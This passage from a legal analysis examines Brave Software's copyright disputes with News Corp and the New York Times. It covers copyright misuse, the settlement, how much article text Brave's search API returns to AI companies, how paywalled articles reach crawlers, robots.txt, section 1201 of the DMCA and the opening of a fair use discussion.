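In the best-known case, *Lasercomb America v. Reynolds* (1990), a software company's standard license barred customers from developing competing software for 99 years. The Fourth Circuit refused to enforce the company's copyright because of this misuse, even though the defendants had copied its program and had never agreed to the restriction. Brave asked for a declaration that would have blocked News Corp's infringement claims over Brave's search index, summaries and snippets.

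Part of Brave's misuse theory was that News Corp was demanding payment for fair use. This adds little to the fair use defense. If Brave's copying was fair use, Brave would win without proving misuse, and if it wasn't, News Corp was entitled to ask for money. It would also be harsh to take away a publisher's power to enforce its copyrights only because it was wrong about fair use.

Brave also accused News Corp of demanding payment for its website content in general, including facts and other material that copyright doesn't protect. This argument has better support. In *Assessment Technologies v. WIREdata* (2003), the Seventh Circuit suggested that a company might commit misuse by using the copyright in its database program to block access to public property-tax data. But the company had not collected that data, whereas News Corp wrote its articles. News Corp's letter, as quoted by Brave, also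 demanded compensation for the use of "News Corp's copyrighted content", which is hard to read as a demand to be paid for facts.

News Corp denied any misuse and said it had never refused to license its articles, "even to Brave". In New York, Brave would need to show misuse by the newspapers themselves, so News Corp's letter wouldn't help Brave's case. The contents of the Times's own requests to Brave are not public.

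Alongside its misuse claim, Brave made an argument about competition that is stronger as policy than as law. By Brave's figures, Google has nearly 90 percent of the search market and Bing has most of the rest, while Brave has less than 1 percent after more than ten years of development. DuckDuckGo and Yahoo take their results from Bing, so Brave considers itself the only American alternative to Google and Bing. If publishers can charge for indexing, Google and Microsoft can afford to pay and a new search engine probably can't. Smaller chatbot makers that buy search data from Brave, such as Cohere and Mistral, would then have to get it from competitors.

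This argument has grown stronger since March 2025, because Microsoft has closed its public search API and Google is about to close one of its own. Brave also suggested a motive, noting that News Corp is a Google partner, but it offered no evidence that Google was involved in the letter.

Copyright law has no exemption for small competitors. Brave's argument also assumes that publishers want to charge for indexing itself, but News Corp said it objected only to the resale. A ruling against selling long excerpts to businesses would leave Brave free to run its search page, but it could still weaken the search engine indirectly. If News Corp is right that the API produced most of Brave's recent growth, revenue from the API may also fund much of the index.

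### From News Corp's letter to the settlement

In its letter of February 27, 2025, News Corp asked for information as well as money. It requested a list of the AI companies that had received its articles, the names and internet addresses of Brave's crawlers, any limits on the length of excerpts, and the terms on which Brave sold them. The four newspapers will need much of the same information. Brave called News Corp's requests unduly burdensome. News Corp also mentioned its lawsuit against Perplexity, which Brave took as a sign that News Corp might seek billions of dollars in statutory damages.

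Brave sued the day before News Corp's deadline. Suing first put the case in Brave's home district in California rather than the Manhattan court where News Corp's companies were already suing Perplexity. According to *News Corp Sued by Brave Software, A Google Search Engine Rival* (Stempel, 2025), the declaration Brave sought would have covered ordinary search and also the use of News Corp's articles in search indexes that can be licensed and sold.

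In June 2025 the two sides agreed to dismiss the case without prejudice, which left Brave free to sue again, and they tried to negotiate a license. News Corp says the talks lasted nearly a year and that it believed they had reached a deal before Brave withdrew.

The newspapers would have a weak argument if they presented those talks as an admission that Brave needed a license. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994), the rap group 2 Live Crew had offered to pay for the right to parody a song and went ahead after the publisher refused. The Supreme Court did not hold the offer against the group, because the offer might have been a good-faith attempt to avoid a lawsuit.

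Brave sued again on May 19, 2026, opening a new case that went to Judge Jon Tigar in Oakland, though Stempel described the filing as a revised complaint. Brave again accused News Corp of attacking "Brave's core, traditional search engine product" and defended its snippets and "high-level summaries" as fair use.

On July 21, News Corp answered the complaint, and the publishers of the Wall Street Journal and the New York Post filed their counterclaims. *News Corp accuses search engine Brave of AI copyright infringement* (Tani, 2026) reports that News Corp announced the claims the same day. News Corp's British and Australian companies, which Brave had also sued, moved to dismiss the complaint.

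The settlement in early December ended the case before the court decided whether Brave's copying was fair use. The four newspapers will probably want to see the agreement. If Brave promised to pay for articles, they could cite the agreement as evidence that Brave can buy licenses and that its use of news has a market price. They could ask for it in discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents, though Brave would probably resist.

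The settlement also removed one way for Brave to delay the New York cases. While the California case was open, Brave could have asked the Manhattan court to wait for its outcome or to transfer the newspapers' suits to California. That request would have been hard to win because the newspapers were not parties to the California case. Brave can still seek a transfer for convenience, since it is based in San Francisco and many of its witnesses are probably there. But judges usually give weight to a plaintiff's choice of its home court, and the Times and the Daily News are both New York papers.

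## How much article text the API returns, and who received it

The newspapers have good evidence that Brave's API can return a whole article, but much weaker evidence about which AI companies have received one. Public information about the API's output comes mostly from one test by the Times, a few measurements by News Corp and Brave's documentation. Brave's marketing is the main public source on who its customers are.

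### The Times's test

The Times queried the API about one of its own stories and got back 1,291 of the story's 1,295 words, or 99.7 percent. Rijo's opening summary and Novaknown's account both give that result, but not the story's title, the date of the test or whether the story was behind the paywall. They also omit the query, the part of the API used, its settings, the returned text and how the words were counted. The Times's complaint may fill some of these gaps.

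Most Times articles are for subscribers, so this one probably was too, but if the Times had made it free to read, the test would not be evidence about paywalls. Brave may also have taken the text from another newspaper's website, since other newspapers republish Times stories. Each reply gives the address of every page it draws on, so the output should show which site the text came from. A customer can also request the time of Brave's last visit.

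The query matters more. LLM Context answers questions and does not fetch a web address supplied by the customer, according to Brave's *Service APIs* documentation. If the Times used LLM Context, it had to send a query of at most 75 words, which might have been an ordinary reader's question, the story's headline or a sentence copied from the story. A nearly complete article in reply to an ordinary question would be the most damaging to Brave, because chatbots routinely send such questions. Customers can also restrict a search to one website, so that pages from other sites don't take up space in the reply.

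It is also unclear whether the 1,291 words arrived in a single reply. Someone who asked a dozen questions about the Ash Street bridge could collect different paragraphs of the Millbrook Courier's investigation each time and combine them. That would still show that Brave held the article, but a chatbot that asked one question wouldn't receive all of it.

The counting method probably makes little difference. Even a crude method that credited every word of the story found anywhere in the reply could hardly give a summary 99.7 percent. Almost any long English text would score fairly high, because words like "the" and "said" make up much of a news story, but the story's names, figures and quotations would be missing unless the reply contained the passages they came from. The API ranks passages by relevance, so it may have returned them out of order, but the sentences would still be the Times's.

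If the Times reported its result accurately, Brave held essentially the whole story and its API would send it to a customer. That would rule out any defense that the API can return only short excerpts. Brave might object that the customer here was the copyright owner, which can't infringe its own copyright. The Eighth Circuit, whose rulings don't bind the Manhattan court, rejected a similar argument in *Olan Mills v. Linn Photo* (1994), where a portrait studio had sent an investigator to a photo lab to order copies of its pictures.

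One test can't show how often the API returns whole articles, or that any AI company ever requested this article. The Times chose the story, wrote the query and decided which result to publish. It would have got this result on its first attempt if the API returned nearly all of every Times story, but it could also have found one like it in an afternoon if the API did so for only one story in a hundred.

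Perplexity has already raised this kind of objection in its own case. According to Bloomberg Law's *CNN Files Latest News Copyright Suit Against Perplexity AI*, it told the court that the Times and the Chicago Tribune had given just 11 examples of outputs resembling their articles, and no supporting facts for 3,234 of the 3,240 works they were suing over. Brave could make the same objection to a test that covers one story, since the Times claims more than 10 million registered works. But plaintiffs usually get access to the defendant's records before they have to prove the full extent of the copying.

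A low rate could still mean a large number of articles. In its December 2025 complaint against Perplexity, The New York Times pointed to a July 2025 study which found that Perplexity's APIs cited Times content in 1.7 percent of their outputs. Brave reported billions of calls a week. If Times pages turned up equally often in Brave's replies, two billion calls would produce 34 million replies with Times content. If one in a hundred of those held nearly a whole story, Brave would be sending out 340,000 such stories a week. Both rates are guesses for Brave, and the true number could be far higher or lower. But Brave would need to show that such replies are very rare before their rarity helped it much.

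### News Corp's measurements

News Corp examined an earlier version of the API, on a plan Brave called Data for AI. It took its measurements before March 2025, when, by its account, Brave stopped copying from News Corp's websites.

According to News Corp's July 2026 filing, an extra snippet at that time contained about 150 to 260 words of verbatim text, and the API returned up to five for each search result. Five snippets would total about 750 to 1,300 words, enough to cover between 58 percent and all of the Times's 1,295-word story if none of them overlapped.

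The examples that News Corp measured are much shorter than the total for five extra snippets. It reported about 215 words from a New York Post article, 140 from an article in Barron's, its financial weekly, and 120 from a Wall Street Journal article. The last two are below the 150 words that News Corp gives as the minimum for a single extra snippet.

These figures fit Brave's description of the product better than News Corp's. All three are below the roughly 250 words per website that Brave's stated limits allowed in 2025. News Corp gives about the same length for one long snippet, so it may have counted a set of five short snippets as one long one and then multiplied by five again. If so, the 1,300-word maximum is about five times too high for that period. This is only an inference from the numbers, and the raw output would show whether it is correct.

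News Corp says the API reproduced a New York Post article in full, "with minimal changes". That claim is harder to reconcile with Brave's description. News Corp does not give the article's length. The Post runs many short items, and one of 250 words would have fitted within Brave's limit, but if the API reproduced a much longer article in full, Brave described its own product wrongly.

News Corp called its examples "the ordinary output" of the API. The examples were three excerpts and one complete article, all chosen by News Corp, the accuser, so they can't establish what the API ordinarily returned. They do show that the Times isn't the only publisher to report that the API returned long passages, and that Brave's API was returning publishers' sentences word for word well before LLM Context existed.

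Brave still offers extra snippets, but they are unlikely to have produced the Times's result, which more likely came from LLM Context. Even by News Corp's figures, the API would have had to send five extra snippets of nearly the maximum length that fitted together almost perfectly.

### What Brave's settings allow

Brave's published limits for LLM Context are more than large enough for a whole news story. The limits below come from Brave's documentation in early December 2026, with approximate word equivalents.

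| Limit | Lowest setting | Default | Highest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text from one page | 512 tokens (380 words) | 4,096 tokens (3,000 words) | 8,192 tokens (6,000 words) |
| Text in the whole reply | 1,024 tokens (770 words) | 8,192 tokens (6,000 words) | 32,768 tokens (25,000 words) |
| Pages in the reply | 1 | 20 | 50 |

The Times's story would be roughly 1,700 tokens, less than half the default limit for one page. A customer using the default settings could therefore receive all of it, and the Times wouldn't have needed to do anything unusual to get its result.

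Competition from other pages normally keeps one article from filling a reply. Brave's software picks passages by relevance, though, and doesn't give each page an equal share. If twenty pages split the default reply equally, each would get about 300 words, less than a quarter of the Times's story. When forty outlets cover the same press conference, each will probably contribute a paragraph or two. But the Courier's investigation of the bridge might have almost no competition, and nearly every paragraph in it would be relevant to a question about the bridge. The API is therefore probably most likely to return long passages from the articles that cost the most to report.

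Customers can also loosen the relevance filter or switch it off. With the filter off, Brave returns everything it extracted from the pages, up to the token limits. The default, "lenient", is the loosest of the three settings that filter results.

However, AI companies have a reason to request less text, because they pay to run their own models and every extra passage gives the model more to process. Brave advises customers to use the smallest limit that meets their needs, and suggests 2,048 tokens for a simple factual question. A reply of that size could hold the whole Times story but little else. If the big customers follow this advice, nearly complete articles will be less common than they would be at the maximum settings. Brave has published no figures on the settings these customers use.

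These limits may have been different when the Times ran its test. Brave introduced new software for extracting page text on July 31, 2026 and has since retired the old version. If the Times ran the test on the old version, nobody outside Brave can repeat it under the same conditions.

Brave also used to limit the number of snippets. Brave's *AI Search*, a reference page from after the July update, lists a default maximum of 50 per page and 50 per reply, both since removed. Those limits probably wouldn't have cut the Times's story short, because a news story of that length might produce thirty or forty snippets if Brave's software split it at every paragraph. The page lists the same token limits as the table, so there was already room for a whole article before the latest change.

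Brave would have trouble dismissing long excerpts as a malfunction, because it tells developers that LLM Context supplies page text at a length that suits a language model, "without need for further scraping". The customer therefore shouldn't have to visit the newspaper's website to get the text. Brave can still argue that the software is meant to select the relevant parts of a page, and that returning a whole page is a side effect of a query that matched all of it.

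### The Chicago Tribune article

An answer from Brave's AI tool contained over 1,200 words of a single Chicago Tribune story, according to Novaknown, which credits Katz's report on the lawsuits. A language model that Brave runs wrote the answer to a user's question, and no outside AI company was involved.

The example is still relevant to the API. A language model can reproduce 1,200 words of a newspaper article only if the text is in its prompt or if it memorized the article in training. A model is unlikely to have memorized that much of a single story in a regional paper, so Brave's software almost certainly put the text in the prompt. Brave's chatbot, Ask Brave, gets its text from LLM Context, the same service Brave sells to customers. If Ask Brave produced the answer, LLM Context had probably returned at least 1,200 words of a Tribune story, which is close to what the Times got from the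 API for its own articles.

That makes the Tribune example a second, indirect and less precise case. Novaknown doesn't give the article's length, so 1,200 words could be nearly all of a typical news story or a third of a long feature. The model may also have run several searches before it answered. Novaknown doesn't give the question either, but chatbots usually summarize what they retrieve, so a verbatim answer of that length suggests that whoever ran the test asked for the article's text. Few ordinary users would do that, except perhaps those trying to get around a paywall.

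### Which AI companies bought from Brave

The Times and the three other papers name the same five customers, according to Stanciuc, who reviewed the three papers' complaint. Novaknown also lists the five but later states that neither suit names the buyers, which appears to be a mistake. The three papers allege that Brave has given "stolen copyrighted content" to "many" AI companies, including these five, according to a passage from The Verge that Slashdot reprints.

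Proof that the companies are customers is not enough to establish that allegation. An AI company could buy millions of searches from Brave without receiving a particular newspaper's articles, and it could receive those articles for its chatbot without training a model on them. There is less public evidence that the companies received the articles than that they are customers, and less still that they trained models on them.

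| Company | Evidence that it is or was a customer | Evidence that it trained on Brave's results | Response to the suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Brave's 2023 post; Anthropic's list of subprocessors | Brave's 2023 post about Claude 2 | No immediate reply |
| Cohere | Brave's marketing; News Corp's filing | None reported | None reported |
| Mistral | Brave's marketing; News Corp's filing | None reported | None reported |
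| Perplexity | News Corp's filing | None reported | Accused the Times of "disinformation" |
| xAI | Only the newspapers' allegation | None reported | No immediate reply |

Cohere, a Canadian developer of models for businesses, and Mistral, its French counterpart, are the easiest customers to confirm, because Brave advertises them. The three papers quote Brave's description of its API as "trusted by the world's top AI labs", with both companies among the examples, according to Bot Mutiny. A company might exaggerate how much a well-known customer uses its product, but inventing one would be a foolish risk.

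In a November 2023 blog post, Brave also wrote about the use of its API by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. When Anthropic added web search to Claude in March 2025, it put Brave Search on its public list of subprocessors, the outside companies that handle customers' data on its behalf. This is good evidence that Claude used Brave for grounding at the time, but the list doesn't include volumes or identify any articles.

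The evidence on Perplexity comes from its opponents. News Corp listed it beside Cohere and Mistral as a customer before February 27, 2025, but only "upon information and belief", which lawyers write when their client believes something but has no direct knowledge of it. News Corp was already suing Perplexity when it made the claim.

Little evidence besides the newspapers' word links xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, to the API. Brave says its API powers "the vast majority" of the largest companies that make language models, and xAI is surely one of the largest. But "the vast majority" isn't all of them, and Brave doesn't say in its launch post which companies it counts.

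The companies have said almost nothing in reply. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic and xAI did not immediately respond to Reuters. Bot Mutiny also reports no comment from Cohere or Mistral. Jesse Dwyer, Perplexity's chief communications officer, told The Verge that the Times was "overpaying its attorneys and underpaying its journalists", and said those journalists could easily have spotted the disinformation in the suit. He did not identify any false statement, so his reply is not a denial that Perplexity buys from Brave.

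Readers can infer little from the other companies' silence. The newspapers could sue any of them next, or demand their records in the Brave cases, so the companies' lawyers have probably told them not to comment.

### Whether they received Times articles

Neither News Corp's filing nor the published accounts of the newspapers' complaints identify a Times article that Brave delivered to any of the five companies. The heavy users still very likely received some Times text, because people ask general-purpose chatbots about elections, wars and restaurant openings, and a search engine with the Times in its index will sometimes return Times results. A large customer would have received no Times text only if somebody had filtered it out.

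An AI company worried about legal action by the Times could easily have excluded nytimes.com from its results. The API accepts Goggles, which are lists of rules for promoting, demoting or removing websites, and a single rule can discard everything from one address. Copies of Times stories on other websites would still get through. Whether any of the five excluded the site is unknown. Doing so would give a company a good answer to the newspapers' allegation, and the newspapers could ask for an explanation if none did.

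Brave may not have a record of what it sent to whom. It offers customers an option called Zero Data Retention, under which it says it does not store or log their queries. Brave would still know how many requests a customer made, since it charges by the request, but without the queries it couldn't reconstruct the replies. The newspapers would then have to get evidence of what Brave sent from the AI companies, some of which may keep the retrieved text as part of their users' saved conversations.

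The chatbots' own answers are weaker evidence, because Times text can reach an AI company by other routes. In its suit against Perplexity, the Times accused the company of using software to take articles directly from nytimes.com and from other platforms. If that is true, a Times paragraph in one of Perplexity's answers could have come from Perplexity's own copying, from Brave or from both. The Times can consistently make both accusations, but to use the paragraph as proof of either, it would have to show where Perplexity got it.

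### Whether they trained on them

The three papers claim that AI companies use Brave's index to train their models, to "respond to specific user queries", or both, according to the wording that Slashdot reprints. That wording means the papers can win on grounding alone, and it suggests that they don't yet know which customer did which. Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content* describes the accusation more narrowly, as selling scraped news to AI companies for training data.

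Brave charged extra for "storage rights" in its older premium plans, and these rights covered keeping text for training. They are the best evidence that Brave expected some customers to train on the results, since it presumably would not have sold the permission otherwise.

But the public evidence doesn't show which of the five companies, if any, paid for storage rights. Buying them wouldn't prove that a company trained a model on the search results either, because a chatbot company could store results for other reasons, such as saving money. If ten thousand people ask about the Ash Street bridge on the same morning, saving one reply from Brave costs less than paying for the same search ten thousand times.

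Brave's current terms may make the question easier to answer. Storage and training now require a custom plan, so Brave should have a separately negotiated contract with every customer permitted to do either. A customer that trained without permission wouldn't appear among those contracts.

Brave's blog post of November 2023 is the only public statement that connects a named company to training. In the passage that the three papers quote, Brave wrote that Anthropic had used the API "to train their latest model, Claude 2, on high-quality data". Brave said the aim was to improve Claude's answers to queries that rely on retrieved text.

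Taken literally, that is training as well as grounding, though the purpose suggests a fairly small and specialized kind of training. Developers first train a language model on an enormous body of general text, then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples of the behavior they want. Teaching a model to answer from search results requires examples that contain search results, which Brave could supply.

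The dates also support this. Brave opened the API in May 2023, and Anthropic released Claude 2 that July. Two months is enough time to fine-tune a model on search results, but probably not to collect them and train a large model from scratch, unless Anthropic had access before the public launch.

The quotation has other limits as evidence. It is Brave's account of a customer's work, written to promote the API, and marketing departments don't always carefully distinguish training a model from connecting it to a search engine. It doesn't mention the Times or any other newspaper. Bot Mutiny quotes the passage from the three papers' complaint and notes that Brave's original post was not consulted. Claude 2 is several generations old, so the post doesn't show how Anthropic has used Brave's results since.

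The age of the post may also matter legally. A copyright owner has three years to sue, and federal courts in New York generally count from when the owner discovered, or should have discovered, the infringement. The newspapers filed their suits within a month of the post's third anniversary. If they wanted to hold Brave responsible for the training of Claude 2, Brave could argue that they should have known about it by mid-2023, because Brave's advertising for the API had by then drawn public accusations that the company was selling copyrighted text for AI training.

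## How paywalled articles could enter the index

If the story in the Times's test was for subscribers only, Brave presumably obtained it without paying. Its crawler may not have had to bypass the paywall, because the text of paywalled articles can become available in several other ways. How Brave got the text matters most under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing technical access controls on copyrighted works. It matters less for ordinary copyright infringement, since copying a free article can also infringe.

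### How paywalls leak

In the weakest paywall design, the server sends the full article to every visitor, and a script in the visitor's browser then covers most of it with a request to subscribe. A reader sees only part of the article, but a crawler that saves the HTML gets all of it. In March 2011, as the Times was introducing its paywall, the developer David Hayes removed it with four lines of JavaScript, which worked because the article had already reached the browser. This is little evidence of how the Times's paywall works today, and Google now advises publishers not to rely on scripts that hide text.

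A crawler can also collect articles from a newspaper that gives each visitor a few free ones a month. The newspaper often counts them with a cookie, a small file that the website stores in the visitor's browser. A crawler that doesn't keep cookies looks like a new visitor on every page, so it may never reach the limit.

A stricter server sends the full article only to subscribers and the opening paragraphs to everyone else. But newspapers want their stories to appear in search results, and Google can't match a search to text its crawler hasn't received. Google therefore allows publishers to send the full text to its crawler, Googlebot, while showing readers a paywall. The publisher has to label the restricted text in the page's code so that Google doesn't treat the difference as cloaking, a form of spam.

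To make this exception, the Courier's server has to recognize Googlebot. Browsers and crawlers normally identify themselves with a line of text called a user agent, but any program can send any user agent, and Google warns publishers that other crawlers often fake Googlebot's. A newspaper that doesn't also check that the request comes from one of Google's internet addresses would give the full article to any program that sent Googlebot's user agent.

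A crawler might also find the bridge story without visiting the Courier. Newspapers license articles to other papers and news portals, some of which have no paywall, and readers paste articles into forums or save them in web archives. News Corp suspected Brave of collecting its articles this way.

Finally, a crawler's operator can deliberately defeat a check. It could log in with a subscriber's password or fake Googlebot's user agent. If the newspaper blocks any address that requests too many pages, the operator could spread its requests over thousands of addresses.

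### The likeliest route for Brave

According to Katz's article, the suits allege that Brave "bypassed paywalls". Rijo, Stanciuc and Bot Mutiny connect this with Brave's browser, which bypasses paywalls for readers. It is unclear what method of bypassing paywalls, if any, the newspapers allege that the crawler supplying the API used.

In Brave's defense, Novaknown says that many newspapers let search crawlers read paywalled articles under Google's rules, and that Brave reaches those pages "the same way Google does". The first claim is right, but the second is doubtful. On Brave's community forum, koihic.miyaji asked in *Is Bravebot Masquerading as Googlebot?* whether the crawler had ever imitated Google's. Josep Pujol, Brave's head of search, replied that Brave uses no other company's user agent, only "standard end-user user-agents", meaning those of ordinary browsers. If that is true, a newspaper's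 server would treat Brave's crawler as a reader without a subscription, and the newspaper would have no reason to send it text reserved for Google.

If a website sends the full article and hides it afterward, an ordinary browser still receives the text. The newspapers' complaint about Brave's browser makes this route more plausible. A paywall blocker usually stops the script that hides the article, so it can reveal only what the server has already sent. If Brave's blocker opens the newspapers' articles this way, their servers were sending the full text to people who hadn't paid, and Brave's crawler could have saved it. This wouldn't follow if the blocker works differently, for example by fetching the article from an archive.

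News Corp's measurements loosely fit the idea that Brave's crawler receives the same text as a non-subscriber's browser. The API returned the longest passages from the New York Post, which is mostly free to read, and shorter ones from Barron's and the Wall Street Journal, which have strict paywalls. The crawler may have received only the opening paragraphs of the paywalled articles. But four articles are too few to establish a pattern, and Brave's limits on excerpts could also explain the shorter passages.

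News Corp thought Brave had the full articles. It called Brave's business "theft by a masked intruder", but its counterclaims didn't include one under section 1201. News Corp may have had no evidence that the crawler had bypassed the Journal's paywall, or it may have thought the infringement claims were enough.

Some browser users send Brave data through the Web Discovery Project, which helps its crawler. A more serious possibility is that a subscriber's browser could, in theory, send Brave an article that only a subscriber could open. No publisher appears to have accused Brave of this. Brave has published the project's code, so outsiders can look for signs that it collects such articles.

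### Keeping out a crawler with no name

A website lists its rules for crawlers in a file called robots.txt, which a crawler is supposed to read before it requests other pages. The Courier's file might contain these three lines:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: ClaudeBot
Disallow: /
```

GPTBot and ClaudeBot are crawlers that OpenAI and Anthropic use to collect training data. The slash stands for the whole website, so the file is a request that both stay out, and it leaves the site open to all other crawlers. An asterisk applies a rule to every crawler not named in the file. The file can't block crawlers, so it works only because many companies choose to obey it. Google says its common crawlers always do when they crawl automatically.

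The Courier can't add a line for Brave, because Brave's crawler doesn't identify itself by a name of its own. Botcrawl, a directory of crawlers, includes a user agent called "Bravebot" that has appeared on websites, but lists the identification as low-confidence. The name alone can't establish that a visit came from Brave, so a rule against Bravebot might have no effect.

Brave's policy is for its crawler to follow the permissions a website gives Googlebot, Google's crawler. Brave says on its crawler help page that if Googlebot can't crawl a page, its own crawler won't either. The table shows what this means for a newspaper that wants traffic from Google but doesn't want Brave to have its articles.

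| What the Courier does | What Google gets | What Brave gets |
|---|---|---|
| Bars Googlebot in robots.txt | No new copies | No new copies |
| Admits Googlebot in robots.txt and bars all others | Full access | The same access, under Brave's policy |
| Adds a general "noindex" tag to an article | Must drop the article from results | Must drop the article after fetching it again |
| Sends the full text only to subscribers and verified Googlebot | Full text | Opening paragraphs, if Pujol's description is right |

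Barring Googlebot would badly hurt a newspaper, because it affects Google News, Google Images and the Discover feed as well as ordinary search, which Google dominates. A general noindex tag also removes the article from Google. If the Courier combined the tag with a ban in robots.txt, the tag would have no effect, because a crawler that obeys the ban never reads the page.

The second row is the most awkward for Brave. A website owner who allows Googlebot and blocks all other crawlers has clearly refused Brave, even without knowing the name of Brave's crawler, and under its stated policy Brave ignores that refusal.

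Novaknown describes a newspaper's choice about admitting Google and Brave as "both or neither". That is accurate for robots.txt, but a newspaper with a strict paywall can give Google more text than it gives Brave. To do this, it would have to stop sending hidden articles to non-subscribers, perhaps stop offering free samples, and check the IP addresses of visitors that claim to be Googlebot. Even then, Brave might find copies on other websites.

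### Brave's reason and the publishers' answer

Brave explains on the help page that it "must avoid discrimination from websites that allow only Google to crawl them". Pujol put the reason more practically, saying that Brave lacks the resources to contact every website owner who shuts out crawlers other than Google's. This is an obstacle for a new search engine because many owners admit only the crawlers that send them readers, and it can't send many until it has a good index. By relying on Google's permissions, Brave avoids having to negotiate with millions of websites.

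News Corp answered that Brave had publicly admitted to masking its crawler so that publishers "cannot detect or reliably block" it. On its help page, Brave confirms only that the crawler has no distinct user agent, which leaves open whether publishers could detect it by other means, such as unusual patterns of requests. Detecting a crawler from its behavior is much harder than writing two lines in a text file, though, and a mistake could lock out real readers.

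Brave's reason is a better defense of its search engine than of its API. A newspaper that admits Googlebot, usually in return for traffic, has not thereby agreed to let another company sell its text to chatbot makers. Brave could let publishers refuse such sales without exposing its search engine to the discrimination it fears. Google already offers a similar option, letting publishers block Google-Extended in robots.txt to keep their pages out of training and some grounding for its Gemini models while leaving them in Google Search. If many publishers opted out, Brave would have less to sell, which may be one reason it doesn't offer such an option.

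### The browser's paywall blocker and section 1201

The newspapers' circumvention claim targets a setting in the Brave browser called "Paywall blocker". According to Bot Mutiny, the three papers say Brave promotes it as a way to "Bypass Paywalls". The setting changes what one reader sees on a page and does not affect what Brave sells through its API, so a ruling on the blocker would not decide whether the API infringes.

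Rijo reports that the newspapers rely on two prohibitions in Section 1201. Section 1201(a)(1)(A) prohibits circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Section 1201(a)(2) prohibits supplying a tool for such circumvention if the supplier designed it primarily for that purpose, if it has little other commercial use, or if the supplier markets it for circumvention. The phrase "Bypass Paywalls" could therefore count against Brave even if the browser has many other uses.

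A measure counts as an access control if, in its ordinary operation, people can reach the work only by using information or a process that the copyright owner has authorized, such as a password. Circumventing the measure means avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing it without the owner's authority.

This claim gives the newspapers two advantages. Fair use is probably no defense, because the Second Circuit held in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a case about software for decrypting DVDs, that the law covers circumvention itself, regardless of how people use the work afterward. Statutory damages also run from $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, whereas infringement allows only one award per work. Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026) reports that SerpApi calculated the minimum damages in that suit at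 $7.06 trillion, based on Google's count of the acts.

Brave will probably reply that a script that covers up an article doesn't control access to it. In *Lexmark v. Static Control Components* (2004), the Sixth Circuit held that a printer maker's authentication system didn't control access to a program that any owner could read directly from the printer's memory. The court compared the system to a lock on the back door of a house whose front door has none. Brave could make the same argument about an article the newspaper has already sent to the reader's computer.

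The newspapers can answer with the trial court's ruling in the DVD case, *Universal City Studios v. Reimerdes* (2000). Judge Lewis Kaplan in Manhattan rejected the argument that the DVD encryption was too weak to be "effective", because the statute's test is how a measure operates, not how hard it is to break. A weak paywall can therefore qualify, but a court would still have to decide whether an overlay on text the reader already has controls access at all.

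### Whether the crawler circumvented anything

The Manhattan court is unlikely to find that ignoring robots.txt violates section 1201. Ziff Davis, which publishes PCMag and Mashable, accused OpenAI of ignoring the file when crawling Ziff Davis websites. Judge Sidney Stein dismissed that claim in December 2025, comparing robots.txt to a "keep off the grass" sign, which states the owner's wishes but doesn't control access to the lawn. The ruling doesn't bind the judge in the Brave cases, but it may help explain why the newspapers aimed their circumvention claim at the paywall blocker.

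A federal court in Pennsylvania had reached a different result in *Healthcare Advocates v. Harding, Earley, Follmer & Frailey* (2007). In that case, the Internet Archive's software read the robots.txt file and blocked public access to any archived page the file covered. The two decisions are compatible, since robots.txt worked as a barrier only because the archive's software enforced it. Brave's crawler applies only the rules for Googlebot, so it can still crawl a site that bans every crawler except Googlebot.

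The suits against SerpApi concern a stronger barrier. SerpApi sends automated searches to Google and sells the results. In January 2025 Google introduced SearchGuard, a system for keeping bots out, and SerpApi got past it with fake browsers and many internet addresses. Google sued SerpApi that December under the same two provisions the newspapers now cite against Brave.

On July 20, 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in California dismissed Google's claims. She dismissed them permanently for search results that contain no copyrighted content, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Gonzalez Rogers dismisses Google's DMCA anti-circumvention claim v. SerpApi* (2026) explains. She dismissed the claims about results that do contain copyrighted content because Google hadn't alleged facts suggesting that SearchGuard was there to control access to copyrighted works, but she let Google try again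 on those claims.

Google then pointed to its licenses for other people's content. In its August motion, SerpApi (2026) questioned whether any copyright owner had authorized Google to use SearchGuard to protect the owner's works. The judge found Google's allegations insufficient and dismissed the remaining claims on November 9. According to Schwartz's *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* (2026), she didn't rule that SerpApi's scraping was lawful. Google had until November 30 to amend its complaint, or the case would end with prejudice.

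The newspapers wouldn't have Google's problem, because they own most of what they publish and put up their paywalls to restrict access to it. Google also won some points that could help the newspapers. Novaknown reports that the judge counted faking browsers, rotating addresses and solving CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to tell people from bots) as circumvention. She also held that offering a circumvention service is enough, even if it isn't sold, which matters because Brave gives its browser away.

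These rulings would support a claim over Brave's crawler only if the crawler had defeated a real check on access. It wouldn't have done so by saving an article that the server sends to everyone, or by finding a licensed copy on another paper's website. Using a browser's user agent is a harder case. Brave can argue that it bypassed nothing if the newspaper's server admits anything that identifies itself as a browser. But the SerpApi rulings would help the newspapers if Brave's crawler tricked a system that tests whether visitors are human.

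An older Manhattan decision would help Brave even if its crawler gave a false identity. In *I.M.S. Inquiry Management Systems v. Berkshire Information Systems* (2004), the court held that someone who logged in with another customer's valid password had not circumvented the password system, because they had used it as intended, although without permission. By that reasoning, the crawler might not violate section 1201, though copying the article could still infringe the newspaper's copyright.

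Reddit is trying to extend section 1201 to the buyers of scraped text. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), it sued SerpApi and Perplexity in Manhattan, alleging that Perplexity used SerpApi to take Reddit posts from Google's results and based its answers on them. Both companies moved to dismiss. Masnick (2026), in *Judge Rejects Google's Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped*, objects that Reddit's users own the copyright in their posts and that SerpApi was scraping Google, not Reddit. Neither objection would apply if Brave's crawler had bypassed a newspaper's own paywall. If the newspapers found evidence of that, they could try Reddit's theory against the AI companies that bought the articles.

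## Whether selling article text to AI firms is fair use

Brave's copying could infringe the newspapers' copyrights even if its crawler bypassed nothing, so the claims over the API will probably turn on fair use. Courts decide whether a use is fair by weighing four factors that Congress wrote into section 107 of the Copyright Act:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
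2. the nature of the copyrighted work
3. the amount and importance of the part used, compared with the whole work
4. the effect of the use on the market for the work, or on its value

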